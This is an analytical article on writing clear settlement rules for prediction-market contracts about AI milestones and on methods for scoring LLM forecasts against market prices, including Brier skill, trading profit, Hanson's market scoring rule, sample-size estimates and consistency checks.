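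According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the coding benchmark of that name was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. If companies stop reporting scores on a benchmark, a contract that needs a published score may settle as "No" even though models have become better at programming.

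An organization can also remove the measure that a question depends on. Besides the three OpenAI danger ratings described earlier, the AI Digest survey asked about a fourth, for persuasion, meaning the danger that a model could manipulate people. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that this rating would rise. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer and the organizers left it out of the results. If they had counted a missing category as "No", as Polymarket's contract on a coding score would, the average Brier score for these forecasts would have been 0.23, slightly better than always saying 50%, instead of 0.26, slightly worse.

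METR revised its measure of AI progress but did not drop it. The measure, called the time horizon, is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of the test. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two sets of results and found a slope of 1.206. If the versions differed only by a constant factor, the slope would be 1. On the fitted line, a model with twice another's time horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times (2^1.206) the other's time horizon on the new one.

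Suppose someone had used the old version to forecast 16-fold growth in time horizons. If the fitted line held over that range, the new version would show the same improvement as roughly 28-fold growth. A contract on a particular number of hours could then pay out earlier than its traders expected, partly because the test had changed. But the evidence is thin because the line is fitted to only seven systems. The 95% interval for its slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the distortion could be almost nothing.

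Costa audited public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 systems and 12 benchmark versions. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the data wouldn't support it. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon, so predicting one from the other would rest on seven data points.

Fifty-two of the 71 quantitative results, about 73%, came from METR's program. The results are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so an error in METR's approach could affect all of them. Two contracts that look unrelated could also depend on the same test. However, Costa selected the systems for this analysis, so the 73% is a poor guide to METR's share of all AI measurement.

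### "Proved", "checked by computer" and "prize awarded"

A contract on a mathematical milestone has to specify what counts as a proof, who confirms it and how much the AI must contribute, even though a theorem is either true or not.

Under the loosest rule, a contract pays when a company or a newspaper announces a proof. It settles quickly but could pay for a proof that later turns out to contain a mistake. Requiring mathematicians to agree that the proof is correct is safer but slower, and the rule must specify which mathematicians count and what happens if they are still checking at the deadline.

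Checking by computer removes most of this uncertainty. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results. Anyone with the files can run the check, so disputes about the reasoning should be rare. The main risk is in translating the theorem into the checker's language, because the program can't check whether the translation matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. A good rule would include the translated theorem from the start, or name the people who will compare it with the original. A rule that accepts only computer-checked proofs will miss a correct proof that nobody has translated by the deadline.

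The strictest settlement condition is the award of a prize, which can come years after the problem is solved. The Clay institute has a two-year wait, so it can't recognize OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution before late 2028, even if OpenAI changes its mind and seeks the prize. A contract on the award therefore mostly predicts the institute's procedures and whether the solver wants the money.

The rule also needs to specify which result counts. The official Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how liquids and gases flow, can be solved by proving either that smooth solutions always exist or that they can break down. A contract on "AI proves that smooth solutions exist" would pay nothing if an AI solved the problem by proving that they can break down.

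The AI's role is the hardest part to define. The expert panel's question on the Millennium problems also counted substantial help from AI, while one of the Metaculus questions requires an AI to work independently. OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem and ran thousands of agents on it. To judge whether those agents worked independently, someone would have to decide whether choosing the problem and setting up the agents counts as help. That decision could change the outcome even though the mathematics would be the same.

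### Who decides when a rule is unclear?

A dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl shows how two exchanges can settle nearly the same question differently. According to the law firm Steptoe, traders put about $57 million into contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the halftime show, including $47.3 million on Kalshi. She appeared briefly among the dancers, mouthing the lyrics without a microphone.

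Polymarket decided that Cardi B's live appearance on stage counted and paid the Yes contracts. Kalshi's rules excluded people who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument, which seems to favor No, but Kalshi judged it unclear whether she had sung. It stopped trading and settled at the last price, so a Yes contract paid 26 cents and a No contract 74 cents. A Yes trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these exchanges, and asked for about $3,700. The commission responded that the exchanges write their own rulebooks.

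Settling at the last price makes it impossible to judge whether that price was accurate. If the outcome counts as 0.26, a price of 26 cents gets a perfect Brier score whatever happened on stage. The table shows the scores for that price and for an invented forecast of 90%:

| Forecast | Polymarket's decision (Yes) | Kalshi's decision (26 cents) | If Kalshi had decided No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
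| 90% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The 90% forecast is excellent under Polymarket's decision and poor under Kalshi's. Anyone who uses settled contracts to compare forecasters should leave out contracts that an exchange settled at its own price.

The exchanges also differ in who makes these decisions. Kalshi makes its own. For the LiveBench contract, it can open a review "at its sole discretion", and it can set the payouts if it can't determine the score on the day.

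Polymarket uses the UMA Optimistic Oracle, which Prediction Hunt lists as the system that settles the Arena contract. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set time, it stands. If someone does and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer. The exchange therefore doesn't decide the outcome, but a voter may also have money in the contract.

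Contracts that settle on a number in a published table are probably less likely to be disputed than contracts on whether an AI worked without human help or whether a company has "announced AGI", because anyone can check the number. But the second kind is closer to what many readers want to know about AI.

### What a good rule specifies

The title "a model scores 90% on benchmark X by 31 December" would leave most of these questions open. A clear rule might fill the gaps like this:

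- **Test:** the full set of questions in version 2 of benchmark X. If its makers correct the answer key before the deadline, the corrected scores count.
- **Setup:** the makers' standard software, one attempt per question, no web search and at most $10,000 of computing.
- **System:** any model that the public can use or download, with its normal safety filters.
- **Evidence:** a score published by the benchmark's makers or by one named independent tester. A company's own announcement doesn't count.
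- **Deadline:** publication by midnight New York time on 31 December. Later corrections don't count.
- **Changes to the test:** if the makers replace version 2, the independent tester's scores on the old version still count. If nobody can run it any longer, the exchange cancels the contract and returns the stakes.
- **Disputes:** three named people who don't trade on the contract decide, and they can only choose Yes, No or cancellation.

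The details are invented, and other choices would be just as reasonable. Counting unreleased models, for instance, would measure what AI can do more directly, but outsiders would find those scores harder to check. If the contract requires a public release, the forecast also depends on when companies choose to release their models.

Several parts of this rule follow published advice. Costa asks anyone making a dated forecast to name the benchmark's version, the exact model, the tools and the computing budget. Steptoe advises exchanges to define their terms, name their sources in advance, limit their own discretion and test a rule against awkward cases before trading opens. For a contract on which company will top a leaderboard, the rule should also include an outcome for companies that aren't listed.

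Past AI results could serve as the difficult cases. For example, under the rule above, Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't count because the setup wasn't the standard one. The 70.3% would count if that run had stayed within the limits on attempts and spending, but we can't tell that from the score alone.

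## How could a market price be used to score an LLM's forecasts of AI?

Suppose the benchmark X contract has a clear settlement rule and trades at 10 cents. An LLM that has read the rule but not the price puts the chance at 30%. An organizer could score the forecast against the market in four ways: compare the model's error with the market's after the deadline, calculate what a trader following the model would have earned, pay the model for moving the price, or treat a later price as the answer without waiting for the deadline.

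### Skill against the price

Skill against the price is the price's Brier score minus the model's on the same question, so a positive number means that the model did better. If a model reaches 90% on benchmark X, the LLM gains 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32. If none does, it loses 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. When the true chance is t, the average gain is 0.32t − 0.08(1 − t), which is positive only if t is above 20%. For a price m and a forecast q, the general formula is

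average gain = (q − m) × (2t − m − q)

Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true chance scores better on average. For example, if the LLM's forecast is 30% and the market price is 10%, the LLM beats the market by an average of 0.04 per question when the true chance is 30%, which is the square of the 20-point gap. It trails by the same amount when the true chance is 10%. The two score equally on average when the true chance is 20%, or 18.6% under the log score.

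Subtracting the market price's score from a model's score shows whether the model beat the market. If all the models answer the same questions, this doesn't change their ranking, because the same number is subtracted from each. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The subtraction does help compare models that answered different questions, because it gives less credit for easy ones.

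Whether an LLM beats the market on an AI milestone can depend on which price is used. In July 2025, two nearly identical Manifold questions on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before 2030 stood at 31% and 55%. After OpenAI's solution, an LLM that had said 45% would have had a Brier score 0.17 better than the first price and 0.10 worse than the second.

### Trading profit

An organizer can also calculate what the model would have earned by betting on its forecasts. Suppose sellers offer 400 Yes contracts on benchmark X at 12 cents. Including the fee under Kalshi's formula, they cost about 12.7 cents each, or about $51 in total. If the milestone is reached, the profit is $349, and otherwise the loss is $51. On average, the purchase gains $69 if the LLM's 30% forecast is right and loses $11 if the true chance is 10%.

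The result also depends on the size of the bet. A trader with $1,000 and the logarithmic attitude to risk described earlier would want to stake just under $200. That is nearly four times what the sellers offer at 12 cents, so the trader would have to pay higher prices for the rest. Two equally good forecasters could therefore earn different profits if one answered questions in busier markets. Trading costs also hide small improvements in accuracy. If the true chance is 11% and the model forecasts 11%, its forecast is more accurate than the 10-cent price, but buying a contract at 12.7 cents would still lose money on average.

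In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested LLM forecasts against market prices on 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions that were open in September 2026, 144 of which had settled by the time of scoring. They saved results from several search services every two days until each event, and later had four LLMs (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) forecast from those results without seeing the price. A simulated trader bet $1 whenever a forecast differed from the price by more than five points, and paid half the bid–ask spread and a fee.

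The bets lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar when held to settlement, but the uncertainty was large. GPT-5.6 Terra's 95% interval ran from a loss of 28.7 cents to a gain of 19.1 cents over 231 trades. All four models, however, had significantly worse Brier scores than the market price. Profit is the noisier measure because a cheap contract that wins pays many times its stake. Tao and colleagues did not let the trader buy contracts below 5 cents, since a single win at 1 cent would have determined the total profit. Profits on unlikely AI milestones would depend on a few such wins, and bets on distant milestones would also tie up the stake for years.

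### Hanson's market scoring rule

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule pays forecasters for moving a price, without needing anyone to take the other side. An automated market maker counts the Yes contracts (Y) and No contracts (N) it has sold and calculates

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A buyer pays however much the purchase raises C. The price of a Yes contract is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. The number b sets how much money it takes to move the price. The prices quoted earlier for the Good Judgment Project's automated market maker fit this formula with b = 250.

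Suppose a forecaster buys Yes contracts until the price has moved from m to q. The payoff follows in three steps:

1. The price formula lets us write C as N − b × ln(1 − m). N stays the same, so moving the price to q costs b × ln((1 − m)/(1 − q)).
2. If the event doesn't happen, the contracts pay nothing. The forecaster's result is minus the cost, or b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)).
3. C also equals Y − b × ln(m), so the cost is the number of contracts bought minus b × ln(q/m). If the event happens, each contract pays $1, which leaves a profit of b × ln(q/m).

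With b = $100, an LLM that moves the price from 10% to 30% buys 135 contracts for $25.13. It gains $109.86 if the milestone arrives and loses $25.13 if it doesn't. Its gain or loss is b times the log score of its 30% forecast minus the log score of the original 10% price. Because the log score is proper, a forecaster does best on average by moving the price to its actual probability estimate.

Several models can take turns. If a second LLM moves the price from 30% to 25%, it loses $18.23 if the milestone arrives and gains $6.90 if it doesn't. The organizer's total payment depends only on the first and last prices, and here it can't exceed $230. A model that copies the current price earns nothing. But if two models have found the same fact, the first to move the price gets all the credit. An organizer can avoid this by starting every model from the same price, which is the same as measuring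 skill against the price with the log score.

This rule suits AI milestones better than simulated trading does, because the organizer supplies the depth that a thin market lacks. If no exchange lists the milestone, the organizer can start from a base rate. But the organizer still has to wait for the outcome.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a variant in which each forecaster also chooses a stake. The payment is

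stake × (own score − baseline − c × stake)

where the baseline comes from the other participants' scores and c is a constant. The best stake is then proportional to the forecaster's expected advantage. If the 10-cent price were the only other participant and the organizer used the Brier score, a model that believed 30% would stake 16 times as much as one that believed 15%. An LLM with little to add could therefore stake almost nothing. Luo and colleagues tested the idea on question-answering and forecasting benchmarks and not against market prices.

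### The current price as a stand-in for the outcome

An organizer who can't wait until 2030 could score forecasts against the latest market price. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) originally did this for unresolved market questions, scoring each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day. Once a question resolved, they replaced this score with one based on the outcome. They argued that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as resolution approaches.

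There is a good mathematical reason for the method. If the true chance is t, a forecast q has an expected Brier score of

(q − t)² + t(1 − t)

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so if the later price equals the true chance, squared distance from the price ranks forecasters in the same order as their expected Brier scores. This ranking does not depend on the luck of a single outcome.

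If the market price is wrong, scoring against it penalizes a forecaster who is closer to the truth. Suppose an LLM had given 60% in July 2025 to the Manifold question on the Millennium problems, which stood at 31%. Scored against that price, the LLM would have a squared error of 0.08, and a model that copied the price would have none. Scored against the outcome, which was yes, the LLM's error is 0.16 and the copier's is 0.48. This risk is greater for AI than for next month's inflation figure, because forecasters have made the same large errors about AI.

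*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes ForecastBench's method because an LLM can match the standard just by looking up the current price. Under the original rules, a model could even match it by submitting nothing, because Karger and colleagues replaced a missing market forecast with the crowd's. Dominus reports that ForecastBench now counts a missing forecast as 50%.

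A later price can still show whether the market tends to move toward a model's forecasts. Tao and colleagues also sold each simulated bet at the next forecast date, usually two days later, and lost between 10.9 and 13.8 cents per dollar. Some of this was the cost of trading twice, but prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts. The loss was significant for three of the four models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's interval was less than half as wide as when its bets were held to settlement. Scoring against a later price is therefore quicker and less noisy than waiting for settlement, but it measures whether traders come round to the model's view rather than whether the forecast was right.

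### What scores on market questions reward

An ordinary Brier score also rewards copying when the price is accurate. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its ForecastBench prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a point. Bastani and colleagues run ForecastBench, so they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in it.

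Dominus calculated that copying the market price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's leaderboard in August 2026. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after an adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own models scored 68.1 with the price in their prompts, so they would have done better by repeating it. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a point of the market price on 67% of its questions. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster would often land near an accurate price.

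The index has two other weaknesses. First, its scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026 because the pool of questions got harder, although neither their forecasts nor their advantage over the price had changed. Second, the index isn't strictly proper, and a March 2026 correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* withdrew the claim that it was. With a single question, for example, the index depends only on the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

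*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* measures how much an LLM's forecasts add to the price by fitting two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and one that also uses the LLM's forecast, and comparing their log scores. Adding a second input improves the fit slightly even if it is noise, by 1/(2 × number of questions) on average, so the preprint subtracts that amount. The remaining gain averaged 0.0012 for the LLMs, equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 50.06% instead of 50%. For superforecasters, in the one round with published human forecasts, it was 0.091, equivalent to 54.8%. Putting the price in the prompt improved the typical model's Brier score by 0.033 but barely changed how much its forecasts added to the price.

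Neither analysis comes from an established research group. Dominus is a pseudonym, though the post explains the calculations and links to the code. The preprint lists no individual authors and comes from Vaticinus Research, whose staff build forecasting systems. Both analyses use ForecastBench data, so they don't confirm each other independently.

Tao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Jilin universities provide independent support. On the last forecast before each event, the market price scored 0.176 and the best of the four models 0.217, where lower is better. Blending the models' average with the price gave a worse score than the price alone, 0.189 when the models had half the weight and 0.179 when they had a fifth. The test left out the most capable models of the time, such as Claude Fable 5, and 109 of its 150 questions were about sport and culture.

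*AIA Forecaster* reports a more favorable result. On a set of heavily traded markets, the price beat the LLM system, but a blend of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight beat both. If those questions had already resolved, search results that leaked later information may have helped the system. Better research may also explain the difference. Tao and colleagues' models could read only the saved results, and when those models did much worse than the price, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. A system that searches better might add information that these models could not.

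### A company's claim about Polymarket

Lightning Rod Labs, which trains forecasting models, reported that its Foresight-32B did better on Brier score, calibration and profit than every other LLM it tested, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus. On 25 July 2025 the models forecast 251 Polymarket questions that were due to resolve within a month, had at least $1,000 in trades and were priced between 5 and 95 cents.

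The test was good in some ways, since the models forecast before the outcomes without seeing the market price, and the filters removed questions that were effectively settled. Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.199, against 0.253 for the model it was built from. The market scored 0.170 and beat every LLM in every subject except sport, where Foresight-32B came first. The company's claim is therefore only about other LLMs, and the post gives no confidence intervals for the differences between them.

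The claim about profit is weaker. The rule was to buy one contract when a model's forecast differed from the price by more than the model's average calibration error. If the company measured that error on the same 251 questions, the rule used outcomes that nobody could have known in July. Each model also had a different threshold, so the models bet on different questions. The post doesn't mention fees or the bid–ask spread, which turn many small gains into losses.

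The company kept all the questions that met its conditions, so several could have come from the same event. It also collected every forecast on one day, so a single piece of news in August could have affected many answers.

### How many questions are enough?

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, because each event happens only once.

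Suppose a price is always 20% and an LLM always says 30%, which is correct. On each question, the LLM gains 0.15 on the price if the event happens and loses 0.05 if it doesn't. Its average gain is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.092. For a test at the 5% significance level to detect the difference 80% of the time, the average gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero. The number of questions needed is therefore (2.8 × 0.092 / 0.01)², or about 660. For a correct forecast q and a price m, the general formula is

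questions needed ≈ 31.4 × q(1 − q) / (q − m)²

| Price | Correct forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 165 |
| 20% | 30% | 660 |
| 60% | 70% | 660 |
| 5% | 10% | 1,130 |
| 25% | 30% | 2,640 |

Halving the gap between the LLM's forecast and the market price quadruples the number of questions needed to tell which is more accurate. Lightning Rod Labs' 251 questions, if independent, would be enough to detect that a correct 30% forecast is more accurate than a price of about 14%, but not a price of 20%. The organizer also has to allow for cancelled questions. Bosse and colleagues give a historical cancellation rate of about 8% for Metaculus questions, and at that rate an organizer who needs 660 results should start with about 720 questions.

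AI milestones are not independent, and this matters more than the number of questions. If every pair of results has a correlation of r, then k questions carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions count as about five. Adding more barely helps, since even ten thousand would still count as five. If instead the hundred questions fall into 20 unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 only within each group, they count as about 56. An organizer therefore gains more from covering unrelated developments than from adding questions about the next model from one laboratory.

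Correlated questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about US politics that all depend on who wins an election. An AI version would be 20 milestones that all arrive if a laboratory releases its next model by December and all fail if it doesn't, with even odds. An honest forecaster gives each milestone a 50% chance and is certain to score 0.25. A forecaster who gives each a 100% chance is equally likely to score 0 or 1. Its average of 0.5 is worse, but it tops the leaderboard half the time. If many LLMs compete on such questions, the winner may be one that gambled and got lucky.

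### Safeguards

Under an ordinary Brier score or a stand-in price, a model can score well by copying the market price, so the organizer should hide it. With skill against the price or Hanson's rule, copying earns about zero, so Paleka and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could show the model past prices. Hiding the price tests whether an LLM can forecast without the market's help, while showing it tests whether the LLM can improve on the market.

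Even if the prompt leaves out a market's price, a model could pick it up in training or through a web search. For example, Paleka and colleagues note that people had been betting on Manifold, and explaining their reasoning, since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Tao and colleagues removed search results that displayed the question's own price, which were 6.5% of the total. The four main models they tested were released before they began collecting questions, so the training data could not include prices from the test period.

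The organizer should record the price at the moment of the forecast, along with the best bid and ask and the amounts on offer. Saving the search results then also prevents later information from leaking into the forecast. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after 60 of the questions had settled, one service's results effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of them, despite a filter for pages published before the forecast. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 on those results, compared with 0.224 on the results saved at the time of the forecast.

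Requiring a minimum order-book depth keeps out prices that a small trade could have set. Total trading volume is a poor substitute. Polymarket's year-end contract on Anthropic having the best model had $1,530 in trading volume by June, enough to pass Lightning Rod Labs' $1,000 filter. A better rule might require at least $500 on offer within two cents of the midpoint on each side. Filters on the price itself can exclude the questions that matter most. Tao and colleagues dropped contracts priced below 10 or above 90 cents, so their test would have excluded a market that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026, the same chance the top forecasters gave that summer.

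The model and the traders also need the same settlement text, including the source, the deadline and the tie-break. Otherwise an LLM might forecast which company has the best model while the traders forecast which company ranks first in Arena's table. Recorded outcomes can be wrong even when the text is clear. Bosse and colleagues' automated system got about 5% of outcomes wrong. If "yes" and "no" outcomes are equally likely to be misrecorded, an event with a true chance of 1% is recorded as a "yes" about 5.9% of the time, and a model that correctly says 1% looks overconfident.

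Tao and colleagues dealt with related questions by allowing only one per event. An organizer who wants to keep more can first average the scores within each event, so that Polymarket's five contracts on Arena scores count as one. Events that depend on the same new model would still be correlated. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, so that one lucky guess can't decide every result.

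### Consistency checks

Some tests don't need an outcome or a price. If an LLM gives 30% to a milestone arriving by 2028 and 25% to the same milestone arriving by 2030, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because anything that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests LLMs on ten rules of this kind. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, two wordings of one question must get the same answer, and the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

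Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured each inconsistency in an LLM's forecasts by treating its probabilities as prices from Hanson's market maker, with the liquidity parameter b set to $1, and calculating the profit that an opponent could guarantee. Suppose an LLM gives 40% to "a model scores 90% on benchmark X by 31 December" and 70% to "no model does". The opponent moves the first price down to 34.8% and the second to 65.2%. Whatever happens, the gain on one trade exceeds the loss on the other by about 1.1 cents. They counted a guaranteed profit of 1 cent or more as a failure.

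Forecasters with fewer rule violations tended to have better Brier scores. For some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. The test covered only models from 2024, the newest of which was OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and anyone can already run them on new models.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. An LLM that expected almost no AI progress could pass many of these checks by giving every milestone a 1% chance and its opposite 99%. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules, its Brier score didn't improve.

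Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Their GPT-5.1-based forecaster searched the news, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. They then trained a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the probabilities together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Simply moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the score by less than 3%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the reasoning.

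The same checks work on market prices. Manifold priced two wordings of one question about the Millennium problems at 31% and 55%, which fails the rule that both should get the same probability. By the formula used for the LLMs, an opponent could have guaranteed a profit of about 6 cents, six times the threshold for a failure.
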